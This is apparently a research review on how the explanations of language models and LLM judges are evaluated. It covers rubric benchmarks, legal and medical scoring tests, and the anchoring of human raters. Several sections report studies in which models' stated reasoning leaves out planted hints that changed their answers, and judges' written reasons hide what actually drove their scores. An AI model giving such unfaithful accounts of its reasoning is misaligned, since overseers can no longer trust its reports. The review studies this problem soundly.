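Each criterion in PRBench must test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information the grader needs. One question is how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without having to sell investments. One criterion for this question requires the answer to define the liquidity ratio correctly, and includes the formula for the grader. Another requires at least three numerical warning signs and lists examples.

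A grader with no training in banking could mark many of these criteria by comparing two pieces of text. The expert who wrote them has already decided which formula is right, which steps a bank should take, and that three warning signs are the minimum. The expert has also weighted each criterion from −10 to +10. Even the negative criteria can be easy to mark. For example, one deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code, so the grader only has to check whether the answer mentions it.

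The kappa of 0.60 therefore measures agreement on whether an answer contains what an expert decided to look for. Even on that question, a kappa of 0.59 would mean that the experts disagreed on one in five criteria, if they marked about half of them as present.

In a separate check by Akyürek and colleagues, independent experts approved 93.9% of the criteria. With about 18 criteria per question, another expert would reject roughly one for each question. Approving a criterion is also easier than writing one, so the 93.9% doesn't show that a second expert would have written the same list or noticed what was missing from it. The HealthBench tests with planted errors showed how much a list can miss.

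Kappa also weights every criterion equally, while the final score doesn't. If a question's positive weights add up to 100, a wrong verdict changes the score by ten points on a 10-point criterion but only one point on a 1-point criterion. The judges could therefore match the experts on kappa and still do worse on the most heavily weighted criteria.

Akyürek and colleagues also pooled the verdicts on both models' answers, so readers can't tell whether o4-mini, the judge they chose for its low cost, was more lenient towards GPT-5, which has the same developer. They pooled all kinds of criteria as well. One kind, for finance, covers whether an answer gives the formulas, steps and sources that another professional would need to check it. This kind comes closest to scoring an explanation, but the judges' agreement on it could be well above or below 0.60. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*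 (2026), which compares human and model ratings on six benchmarks, reports that pooled reliability can hide such differences between tasks.

### From checking a step to judging it

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tried both yes-or-no criteria and broad ones on the same texts. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent cases on freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. The court's own reasoning has four steps:

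1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it serve a legitimate aim?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

GPT-5.4 wrote each assessment three times, using a different prompt each time. One prompt didn't mention the steps, one included an expert's description of them, and one used steps that the model had drawn from the court's official guide. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, then rated 30 pairs of these assessments with the court's reasoning beside them. They marked each step as present or absent and scored how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. They also scored how concise the whole assessment was. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the same instructions.

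The judges matched the students on whether a step was present 96% to 98% of the time. This doesn't show that the judges can detect missing steps, because the students marked a step as present about 98% of the time, and a program that always answered "present" would have done about as well. GPT-5.4 included nearly all the steps even when the prompt didn't mention them, so there were very few missing steps to detect.

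Comprehensiveness was harder to score. The model judges agreed with one another much more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09, but their rank correlations with the students' average were only 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they follow a pattern the models share instead of human judgement.

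The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to scores crowded near the top of the scale. Whatever the cause, an average of such scores is mostly noise. If the alpha of 0.09 is treated as a correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three students a reliability of 0.23. Even a judge that perfectly measured what the students had in common would correlate with their average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23, and GPT-5.5's correlation was about two thirds of that.

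The judges' alpha may also be higher because they marked more steps as missing. With the prompt that didn't mention the steps, they marked 8% of steps as missing, twice as many as the students did. Each missing step scores 0, and a few shared zeros among fours and fives can raise alpha a lot. On conciseness, where there were no such zeros, the judges' alpha was 0.08, no better than the students' 0.11.

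The scores for the separate steps are better evidence of a shared habit. The students found GPT-5.4 weakest on necessity under every prompt, while the judges gave their lowest scores to legitimate aim under two of the three prompts. Necessity depends most on practical judgement, so a judge that scores it too generously is least useful on the step where a lawyer most needs a second opinion. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison withheld printouts that a prisoner's family had posted to him. The court accepted that staff couldn't reasonably check large bundles of printouts for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 went through the necessity step but missed this point, and both versions of its analysis in that comparison scored 2.

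Even so, the judges and the students all ranked the expert's prompt first, the guide second and the prompt without steps last. A law firm could have used the judges to choose a prompt, but not to decide how far to trust a particular assessment.

The students' scores wouldn't have settled that either. Across 60 assessments, comprehensiveness averaged 4.27 when GPT-5.4 predicted the court's decision correctly and 4.20 when it didn't, a correlation of 0.08. The 95% interval is roughly −0.18 to 0.33, and wider if it allows for repeated cases, so a modest link is possible. GPT-5.4's predictions were also poorly suited to this test, because the court found a violation in 77% of the cases and, with the expert's prompt, GPT-5.4 was right exactly as often as someone who always predicted a violation.

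### Thirty documents and one expert

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, studied the same court with a different kind of explanation. They trained a small classifier to predict whether the court would find a violation, then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages in the case facts that seemed to drive each prediction. These passages, called rationales, are taken from the original document rather than newly written.

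One legal expert selected passages by hand from ten cases, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. A second expert then read 30 sets of passages, three for each case, without seeing the rest of the facts. This expert judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to reach that finding. The expert found ISR's passages neither supportive nor sufficient in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", stray dates, or clauses that stopped just before the important fact.

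MaRC had the best scores on the study's main automatic measures of faithfulness, so its passages may well have reflected what drove the classifier, but they gave a lawyer no reason to accept the result. Explanations by large language models tend to have the opposite fault, giving convincing reasons that may not reflect what drove the output. We can therefore infer little about those explanations from the expert's rejection of MaRC's passages.

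Namazov and colleagues also asked three open models from 2024 to make the second expert's judgements. They tried this with no examples, with the expert's verdicts and comments on four other cases, and with those comments reworded more formally. The table gives Cohen's kappa for whether the passages were sufficient, with 95% intervals.

| Pair | No examples | Expert's comments | Formal comments |
|---|---|---|---|
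| Llama and expert | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.55) |
| Mixtral and expert | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 (−0.14 to 0.55) | 0.19 (−0.16 to 0.53) |
| Gemma and expert | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.53) | 0.21 (−0.13 to 0.53) |
| Gemma and Llama | 0.27 (−0.04 to 0.57) | 0.40 (0.18 to 0.67) | 0.59 (0.30 to 0.86) |
| Mixtral and Llama | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.53) | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.67) | 0.48 (0.23 to 0.74) |
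| Mixtral and Gemma | 0.19 (−0.17 to 0.56) | 0.52 (0.15 to 0.83) | 0.87 (0.67 to 1.00) |

Thirty documents are too few to say how well any of these models matches the expert. Llama's 0.40 is the best result, but its interval runs from almost no agreement to substantial agreement. All the reference labels come from one person, so the study can't show how often a second lawyer would disagree.

In the bottom row, with the formal examples, Mixtral and Gemma agreed with each other at 0.87, but their kappas with the expert stayed near 0.2. The examples seem to have given the two models a shared way of answering that differed from the expert's. If the models had been checked only against each other, the 0.87 would have looked like success. On the other question, whether the passages supported a violation, agreement between the models was below 0.2 with the same formal examples.

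### Sixteen managers and a strict judge

A judge can also rank explanations almost correctly and still score their quality inaccurately. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, 16 practising managers scored advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten business decisions. Each piece of advice named a choice, justified it and outlined a plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same advice from 1 to 5 on the same four criteria.

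| Criterion | Judge's mean | Managers' mean | Rank correlation with managers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the justification | 3.30 | 4.45 | 0.915 |
| Keeping to the stated constraints | 3.20 | 4.66 | 0.898 |
| Agreement with the decision | 3.50 | 4.59 | 0.700 |
| Actionability | 4.10 | 4.61 | 0.530 |

The 0.915 is high, although with ten pieces of advice its 95% interval is roughly 0.66 to 0.98. A firm could reasonably use this judge to find the weaker justifications in a batch, but it would be wrong to treat the scores as the managers' opinion. With a pass mark of 4, the average justification passes comfortably on the managers' scores but fails on the judge's, so the firm would send back justifications that its managers thought were good.

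It would probably also try to fix the wrong thing, because the judge's lowest average is for keeping to the constraints, where the managers' average is highest. Adding the same amount to every score wouldn't solve this, since the gap between their averages ranges from 0.51 points for actionability to 1.46 for constraints. Each criterion needs its own correction, and the firm would have to check the corrections again on new material. Changing the scale might help a little, as *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that people and models match most closely on a scale from 0 to 5.

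The managers may be wrong. They gave nearly everything close to full marks, and the judge may have detected broken constraints that they missed. Without an independent check of the advice, the study can't determine whether the judge was too harsh or the managers were too generous.

The managers also disagreed a great deal. The correlations between pairs of managers averaged 0.158 and ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. By the formula for averaged raters, a judge no better than a typical manager would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of all sixteen. The judge's correlation was 0.715, so its scores did reflect something the managers had in common. But the advice goes to one manager at a time, and by the same formula the judge's correlation with a typical individual manager is only about 0.33. Its score is therefore a poor guide to what that manager will think.

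Actionability is the least useful of the four scores for deciding whether to trust the advice. In the main experiment, the judge scored advice on 30 decisions before and after experts cleared up ambiguities in the task. Its scores for justification and constraints rose once the task was clear, but its scores for actionability hardly changed, so they did little to distinguish plans based on guesses from plans based on facts.

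### The same score for different reasons

Kappa counts matching verdicts as agreement even when the language model and the expert reached them for different reasons. In one case from the study by Namazov and colleagues, about an eviction in Moscow, the expert rejected ISR's passages because they were random words. Gemma, prompted without examples, also rejected them, but it argued that a property dispute and an eviction don't interfere with private or family life. This legal argument was bad because the article in question also protects the home, and the court had found a violation.

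In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) looked for such mismatches in cybersecurity. Two experts and two language models rated 71 short technical explanations with the same rubric and wrote a justification for each rating. Cotoranu compared the justifications in two ways.

The first measure, convergence, is how similar two justifications are in meaning. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats the lists as arrows and compares their directions. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, which usually means the texts have little in common.

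The second, diagnosticity, concerns how a justification structures its information, and uses the difference in entropy between texts. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each element's share of the text. It is high when a text is spread evenly over many elements and low when it repeats a few. If the elements are words, four different words have an entropy of 2 bits, while one word repeated four times has an entropy of 0. This measure adds information to the first because two justifications can have the same entropy but be about different things.

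The models' justifications were more alike in meaning and more stable in information structure than the experts'. The experts' justifications varied more even when the experts had given the same rating. Cotoranu concludes that agreement on a rating doesn't imply shared reasons for it.

An average score can hide the problems that someone improving an explanation needs to fix. Suppose two experts each give 3 out of 5 to an explanation of why an email is a phishing attempt. One took points off because it never mentions the forged sender address, the other because an ordinary employee couldn't follow it. Someone who sees only the average of 3 can't tell that there are two separate problems, and adding the address might make the explanation harder to follow.

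The models' greater similarity is harder to interpret. Language models often write in a similar style, which can make their justifications look alike whatever led to the ratings. Cosine similarity can also be high for sentences that contradict each other, such as "The explanation names the right network port" and "The explanation names the wrong network port". A judge's written reasons may also not be what produced its rating, as Marioriyad and colleagues found with their made-up labels. These measures are therefore better at showing that raters gave different reasons than at showing that they reasoned alike. Two experts are also too few to show how much experts in general differ.

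### Criteria for a new question

The results from PRBench suggest breaking a broad criterion into items that a language-model judge can check. In law, general items may not be enough, because a model like GPT-5.4 already includes nearly every standard step. A useful item for the Turkish prison case would be more specific, such as whether the assessment considers the burden on staff of checking printouts. The judge could probably mark that about as well as a lawyer.

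But someone has to write the item first, and here it came from the court's judgment. In a case that no court has decided, a lawyer would have to work out the decisive considerations before the judge could look for them, and would then have much less need of the model's explanation.

Itemised criteria are therefore most useful when the same questions come up repeatedly. A bank that puts the same hundred questions to every new model can pay experts to write the criteria once and let a judge apply them each time. For a new question, a firm may have only a broad score. Before relying on it, the firm should have several experts independently score a few dozen explanations and record their reasons. If they disagree as much as the sixteen managers did, the firm will learn more from those reasons than from a judge's correlation with their average score.

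## Tests that score the explanation itself

Several research groups have built general tests that give explanations a numerical score for quality. Each test's designers have to choose which properties to measure and how to combine the results, and either choice can change which model looks most trustworthy.

### LExT and its joining rule

*LExT*, from April 2025, scores a model's explanations from 0 to 1 for plausibility and faithfulness, then combines the two scores. The paper tests six small language models on two sets of medical questions. QPain describes patients in pain and asks about their treatment, while PubMedQA asks about the findings of research papers. Both include experts' explanations.

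Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness starts from the cosine similarity between the model's explanation and the expert's, the same kind of measure that Cotoranu used to compare justifications. But even a blank explanation had a similarity of 0.31 with one expert's sentence. *LExT* therefore multiplies the similarity by a weight: the share of the explanation's medical terms that the expert also used, raised to the power 0.2. Because the exponent is small, an explanation keeps 63% of its similarity even if only one term in ten matches.

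This measures how closely an explanation resembles the expert's text more than whether it is true. An explanation that predicted high parathyroid hormone for the newborn girl would share nearly all its medical terms with one that predicted a low level, so it would probably score almost as well.

Consistency is 1 minus the variance of the similarities when the model answers the same question five times, or answers three paraphrases of it. Numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so consistency hardly ever falls below 0.75. *LExT* gives an example in which a model's explanation was sensible on the first attempt (similarity 0.87) and gibberish on the fifth (0.32). Even if half the attempts scored 0.87 and half scored 0.32, consistency would still be over 0.92. Every model in the study scored at least 0.96, so consistency raises all the plausibility scores by about the same amount.

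For faithfulness, *LExT* describes three measures:

- **Question answering.** A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model says whether the explanation answers them.
- **Counterfactual stability.** The larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer. The tested model gains a point if it switches to that answer and loses one if it keeps its own, and *LExT* rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.
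- **Contextual faithfulness.** The tested model names the five most important words in the question. With all five blacked out, it should say that it can't answer, and otherwise it scores 0. If it passes, its score is the share of times it also declines to answer when only one word is missing.

In 11 of the 12 published results, the faithfulness score is simply the average of the last two measures, without question answering.

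Counterfactual stability and contextual faithfulness can both reward the wrong behaviour. Counterfactual stability gives full marks to a model that abandons a correct diagnosis as soon as it is given a bad argument. Contextual faithfulness penalises a model for still answering when one word is missing, even if the other four are enough to determine the answer. It also favours a model that often gives "don't know" answers. *LExT* suggests that this helped Meditron, a medical model, score a comparatively high 0.59 on QPain.

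The final score can be worked out by hand for Llama 3, a general model from Meta, on QPain. Its correctness is 0.543 and its consistency 0.984, so its plausibility P is 0.764. Its counterfactual stability is 0.405 and its contextual faithfulness 0.764, so its faithfulness F is 0.585. *LExT* joins P and F with the harmonic mean:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F) = (2 × 0.764 × 0.585) / (0.764 + 0.585) = 0.66

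The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and the gap widens as the two numbers move apart. On QPain, Google's Gemma has a plausibility of 0.79 and a faithfulness of 0.23, which average 0.51, but its LExT score is only 0.36. At those values, a small gain in faithfulness raises the LExT score more than 11 times as much as an equal gain in plausibility.

The next table shows what would happen to Llama's score if it failed completely on one component.

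| Llama 3 on QPain | Plausibility | Faithfulness | LExT |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Correctness falls to 0 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Counterfactual stability falls to 0 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Contextual faithfulness falls to 0 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Even with a correctness of 0, Llama would have the best score of the six models, because the runner-up has 0.45. *LExT* takes an ordinary average within each half and uses the harmonic mean only at the last step, so near-perfect consistency makes up for explanations that have nothing to do with the expert's. Similarly, Gemma scored 0 for contextual faithfulness on QPain, and a harmonic mean of the components would have reduced its whole score to 0.

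The medical LExT scores therefore mostly reflect faithfulness, which ranges from 0.18 to 0.65, while plausibility ranges only from 0.63 to 0.79. Apart from one near tie, ranking the models by faithfulness gives the same order as ranking them by LExT. Llama came first on QPain with 0.66, and Gemma came first on PubMedQA with 0.69. Gemma's score was helped by a counterfactual stability of 0.82, which a doctor might well consider a weakness. The researchers report that general models tended to beat medically trained ones, but the medical model MMed-Llama3 beat two of the three general models on QPain.

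### Matching what experts look for

*LExT* needs an expert's explanation for every question. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) designed *T-FIX* to need experts' time only once per task. They chose seven tasks from astronomy, psychology and medicine, such as predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from the first two hours of a patient's emergency record. For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria that experts consider, and ten experts across the three fields corrected the lists. The sepsis list has nine criteria, including an age of 65 or more and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heartbeat.

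GPT-5-mini then scores each explanation. It splits the explanation into single claims, discards those that the patient's data don't support or that don't help explain the prediction, and groups the rest by criterion. It labels each group's match with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). A claim in several groups takes the highest of their labels. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims, with discarded claims counted as 0.

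Suppose an explanation says that a patient is 72, has a temperature of 39°C, has a heart rate of 115, looks unwell and is at high risk of sepsis. The age is a complete match, so it gets 1. The temperature and heart rate, grouped together, meet the inflammation criterion, so each gets 1. Either alone would have been only a partial match. The patient's appearance isn't on the list and the last claim only repeats the prediction, so each gets 0. The explanation's score is 3/5, or 0.6.

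Deleting the last two claims would raise the score to 1, and so would deleting everything except the patient's age. The score penalises irrelevant claims but not omissions, which are often more dangerous in medicine. It also doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. Havaldar and colleagues count "not at risk because the patient is 37" as a complete match with the age criterion because it uses age in the right way, but a 37-year-old can still have sepsis.

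To validate the pipeline, two people reviewed its output on 35 explanations, five per task, giving half marks for partly correct output. Average accuracy was 94% for splitting explanations into claims, 87% for filtering and grouping, and 92% for the final labels. The kappa between the reviewers was 0.72 for the first stage but only about 0.40 for the other two. The low kappa may be partly due to lopsided ratings, since the reviewers approved most of the output. A bigger concern is that the reviewers were the paper's authors, PhD students in machine learning whom the experts had trained.

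The experts reviewed 10 to 20 claims per task and mostly agreed with the labels. The surgical reviewers objected to explanations that described tissue not present in the image, and the cardiac reviewers objected to a 30-year-old being described as of "advanced age". An astronomer pointed out that fading at all wavelengths is typical of many short-lived events in the sky, so it doesn't show that an object is one particular kind of supernova.

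Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote the explanations. The table gives the lowest and highest results with the plainest prompt for the four tasks that have a simple accuracy figure.

| Task | Match with experts' criteria | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying an object in the sky by its changing brightness | 0.63 to 0.89 | 4% to 24% |
| Naming the emotion in an online comment | 0.87 to 0.92 | 27% to 41% |
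| Predicting cardiac arrest | 0.32 to 0.68 | 39% to 68% |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.36 to 0.56 | 59% to 65% |

GPT-5-mini had the top score of 0.89 on the astronomy task but named the right object 19% of the time. Accuracy isn't comparable between tasks, because the astronomy task has 14 possible answers and the sepsis task has two. Within tasks, however, Havaldar and colleagues found mostly weak or insignificant correlations between the score and accuracy. The test examines only what the models wrote, so it can't establish their conclusion that today's best models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning. It does show that a reader shouldn't treat a high score as a sign that the answer is right.

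The choice of judge also matters more than the paper suggests. The paper calls the pipeline robust because three judges produced broadly similar rankings. But on the surgical task, the judge GPT-5-mini ranked GPT-5.2-Pro last of the six models, while the judges Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL ranked it second and first. A hospital choosing the top-ranked model for that task would have picked GPT-5-mini with either of the first two judges and GPT-5.2-Pro with the third.

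### Pass-or-fail checks and single aspects

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) evaluates explanations with a rubric modelled on those that teachers use, without averaging. The first step is to classify the explanation by type. A commentary states a choice and a reason, a justification adds evidence, and an argument adds persuasive language. A good commentary must pass six checks, including grammar, coherence and conciseness. A good justification must also have plausible evidence, and a good argument must meet all these standards and make its stance clear.

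Scoring stops at the first type whose checks the text fails. A wordy explanation with sound evidence is therefore labelled a "bad commentary", and nobody assesses its evidence. A concise explanation with implausible evidence passes the commentary checks and is labelled a "bad justification". Even a minor failure can prevent all later checks, which is a different problem from the one in *LExT*, where high marks elsewhere can hide a failure.

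The collection has 26,420 explanations, written by people and six models for questions on common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading. Two human experts assessed 920 of them, and GPT-4o assessed those and another 4,140. Bad explanations were uncommon. The models' bad explanations were nearly always too wordy, while people's explanations more often failed on coherence.

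The human experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the separate checks. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed their own agreement measures because ordinary ones don't suit nested categories, so these figures aren't comparable with kappas. They deliberately left out fidelity to the model's inner workings and kept explanations of wrong answers in the collection. A "good" rating therefore means the explanation is well made, which is reasonable to measure but provides little evidence about trust.

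An older dataset, *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), shows which aspects of an explanation a model judge can score. Five crowd workers rated each of its 3,500 explanations of common-sense answers on eight criteria. Replacing one worker with one of the three larger models barely changed agreement, and raised it on some criteria. This test is forgiving because five raters form ten pairs, and replacing one rater affects only four of them. If agreement averaged 0.50 between workers but 0.30 between the model and the workers, the overall average would fall only to 0.42.

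The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the workers' majority ratings was 0.93 on whether an explanation contrasts the possible answers, and 0.84 on which answer it supports. On whether it contains unnecessary information, no model exceeded 0.54. As with the Rwandan physicians' ratings, unnecessary information was especially hard for models to score as people do. The models were also a poor substitute for another person. Replacing one of three workers with a model lowered the correlation with the original five-person majority from 0.89 to 0.83.

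### When the rater's background changes the score

All these tests depend on somebody's idea of a good explanation, and experts and lay people can differ on what that is. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest comparison. A separate program had assessed people's credit or diabetes risk, and users had asked it why. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people compared two replies to each of 20 questions. One reply was a filled-in template, and an OpenAI model wrote the other from the same information. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

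| | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness, experts | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Factual correctness, lay people | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility, experts | 3.74 | 4.49 |
| Plausibility, lay people | 3.29 | 4.26 |

The experts found the model's replies less accurate than the templates. The lay people found them slightly more accurate, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.42). Both groups found the model's replies more plausible than the templates.

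Feustel and colleagues suggest that lay people are easily impressed by fluent text. The average ratings only partly support this, since the two groups rated the accuracy of the model's replies almost the same, at 3.82 and 3.79. The groups differed mainly in how they rated the templates, which the lay people may have marked down for being stiff or technical.

The exception was replies about charts showing how much each fact had influenced the program's decision. The researchers had flipped the charts' axis to make them easier for users, and the language model sometimes misread the direction of the bars, which led to errors in its replies. Experts rated these replies much lower for accuracy than lay people did (2.35 versus 3.29).

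The groups were small, and the members of each hardly agreed on accuracy. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02 for the experts and 0.04 for the lay people. The experts specialized in AI rather than lending or diabetes. The study is good evidence that a rater's background can affect a score, but it doesn't show that any single expert's accuracy rating is dependable.

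### Planting a hint

Raters can't tell from an explanation what caused the model's answer, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the question. The simplest method is to ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention hints added to the prompt. In one version, the correct answer in every worked example was option A. In another, the prompt suggested an answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The explanations almost never mentioned either hint and instead gave ordinary-sounding reasons for the wrong answer.

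In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of omission in their medical tests.

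A planted hint gives unusually clear evidence because the researcher knows what changed. But passing the test shows only that the model's explanation mentions that hint. The explanation may still leave out everything else that influenced the answer, and most real questions contain no hint.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and that even adding "Please answer this question" can affect how well it does. If a model switches its answer after one hint, the switch may therefore be an accident. Researchers can address this by repeating the question with and without the hint and comparing how often the answer changes, but this takes many more runs.

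*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard, which counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar questions. The paper argues that models' explanations do help. This standard is closer to what a doctor needs, but it is also weaker. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the one would help an observer predict its sums, even though the model didn't add that way.

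### Removing the stated reasons

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, test the reasons a model gives for its own answers. A reason is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the answer. It is sufficient to the extent that the answer stays the same when that reason is kept and the other changeable information is removed. The second test helps with cases like the newborn's, in which deleting the mention of the palate did not change the answer, but the palate might still have been enough to produce that answer without the mention of the heart.

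The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, used two tasks. In one, a model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisers, using 18 facts about the client. In the other, a model acted as a judge and scored a prompt's risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to extract private data. The model also named, in order, the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers had instructed it to consider necessity and sufficiency when choosing them. They then changed or isolated each factor and ran each altered input three times.

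| Average over eight model setups | Choosing an adviser | Scoring risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor was more necessary than a named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor was more sufficient than a named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The models' lists were clearly better than guesses, since a random choice of three from 18 facts with no ties would leave out a stronger fact 815 times in 816. Such omissions are much easier to avoid in the risk task, because a prompt with only three risky passages has no fourth one to leave out. The lower percentages in that task therefore don't show that the judges understood themselves better than the advisers did.

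Small samples probably add some false alarms. The test compares the strongest of up to 15 unnamed facts with the weakest of three named ones, and each strength comes from only three runs, so an unnamed fact can rank higher by chance. Replacing a risky passage with another of the same kind also changed the risk score by at least one point in about 31% of runs, so some of the apparent necessity is just sensitivity to the wording of a particular sentence.

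Across all the prompts, the judges named attempts to bypass the model's safety rules, when present, more often than any other kind of risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the scores more. A supervisor who relied on the judges' reasons would think they were mainly catching attempts to bypass the rules.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from no reasoning to high reasoning effort, the share of lists that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% to 40% for advisers and from 25% to 3% for risk. The order of the named factors did not improve steadily as reasoning effort increased. Pawar and colleagues used artificial clients and prompts and made the models choose factors from a fixed list, so free-text explanations may do better or worse.

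### What a judge's own reasons are worth

The risk judges chose their reasons from a list, but most judges write theirs freely. Marioriyad and colleagues had six older models compare pairs of plain-language explanations and pairs of stories, and give reasons in their own words. They labelled one text in each pair as new and the other as old, then swapped the labels. With stories, the swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, yet its reasons never mentioned the date. With explanations, swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" moved GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, and its reasons never mentioned those labels either.

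The judges' reasons also mentioned labels that had no clear effect on their choices. The supposed ethnicity of an explanation's author appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons, but swapping the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Searching the reasons for bias would have missed Claude's bias and suggested one in Qwen3 that barely affected its choices.

A judge's reasons can change even when its verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked judges to compare summaries written by language models and by older software, with true labels, swapped labels, impressive but meaningless badges or no labels. They checked whether the verdict changed and, when it didn't, whether the reasons had moved towards the label. They found substantial shifts in both verdicts and reasons.

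The proposed remedy is to make the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then score from those notes without being able to edit them. This made judges much less sensitive to labels than ordinary prompting did, and it gives human readers quotations to check. However, resistance to labels is only part of faithfulness, because a judge could ignore every label and still misreport why it preferred a text.

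Written reasons can still be useful. Havaldar and colleagues required GPT-5-mini to justify its labels because this improved the labels and made mistakes easier to find. A correct reason, such as "the dose is ten times too high", is valuable even if something else led the judge to its score.

To find out what drives its judge's scores, a hospital has to experiment on the judge. Suppose the judge's stated reason for giving the newborn's explanation a 5 is the heart defect. The hospital can delete the passage about the defect and see whether the score falls, then keep only that passage and see whether the score holds. Running both tests three times for each of three stated reasons would take 18 extra verdicts. At the 5 cents per verdict in Croxford and colleagues' study, that is 90 cents per explanation, which is affordable for a sample but 18 times the cost of the original score.

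## When experts and models see each other's judgements

In most of the agreement studies, experts and model judges scored the same texts without seeing each other's scores. In everyday practice, this separation is often not kept. A model judge scores a text in seconds, so its score can be on the screen before the expert has read anything, and checking a score looks like less work than producing one. But the expert's rating then depends partly on the model's, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence about either.

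### Raters who see a suggestion first

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Workers chose which of 20 labels, such as "family and friends" (as an influence on someone's decision), fitted each excerpt. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

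One group of workers had no help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels, one as plain text, one as text that identified them as AI-generated, and one already highlighted on the form. Workers could ignore the suggestions. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81% to 87% |
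| At least four of five | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All five | 8% | 28% to 38% |

In the top row, majorities adopted roughly 70% to 80% of the suggestions they would otherwise have left out. Telling people that the labels came from an AI did not notably change how helpful they found the labels.

GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time may have been spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. About 12% of answers to comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. The checks covered only easy cases, so they don't show whether the suggestions affected understanding of harder ones.

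The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about New Yorkers. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19. A health department planning a campaign could draw different conclusions from the two sets.

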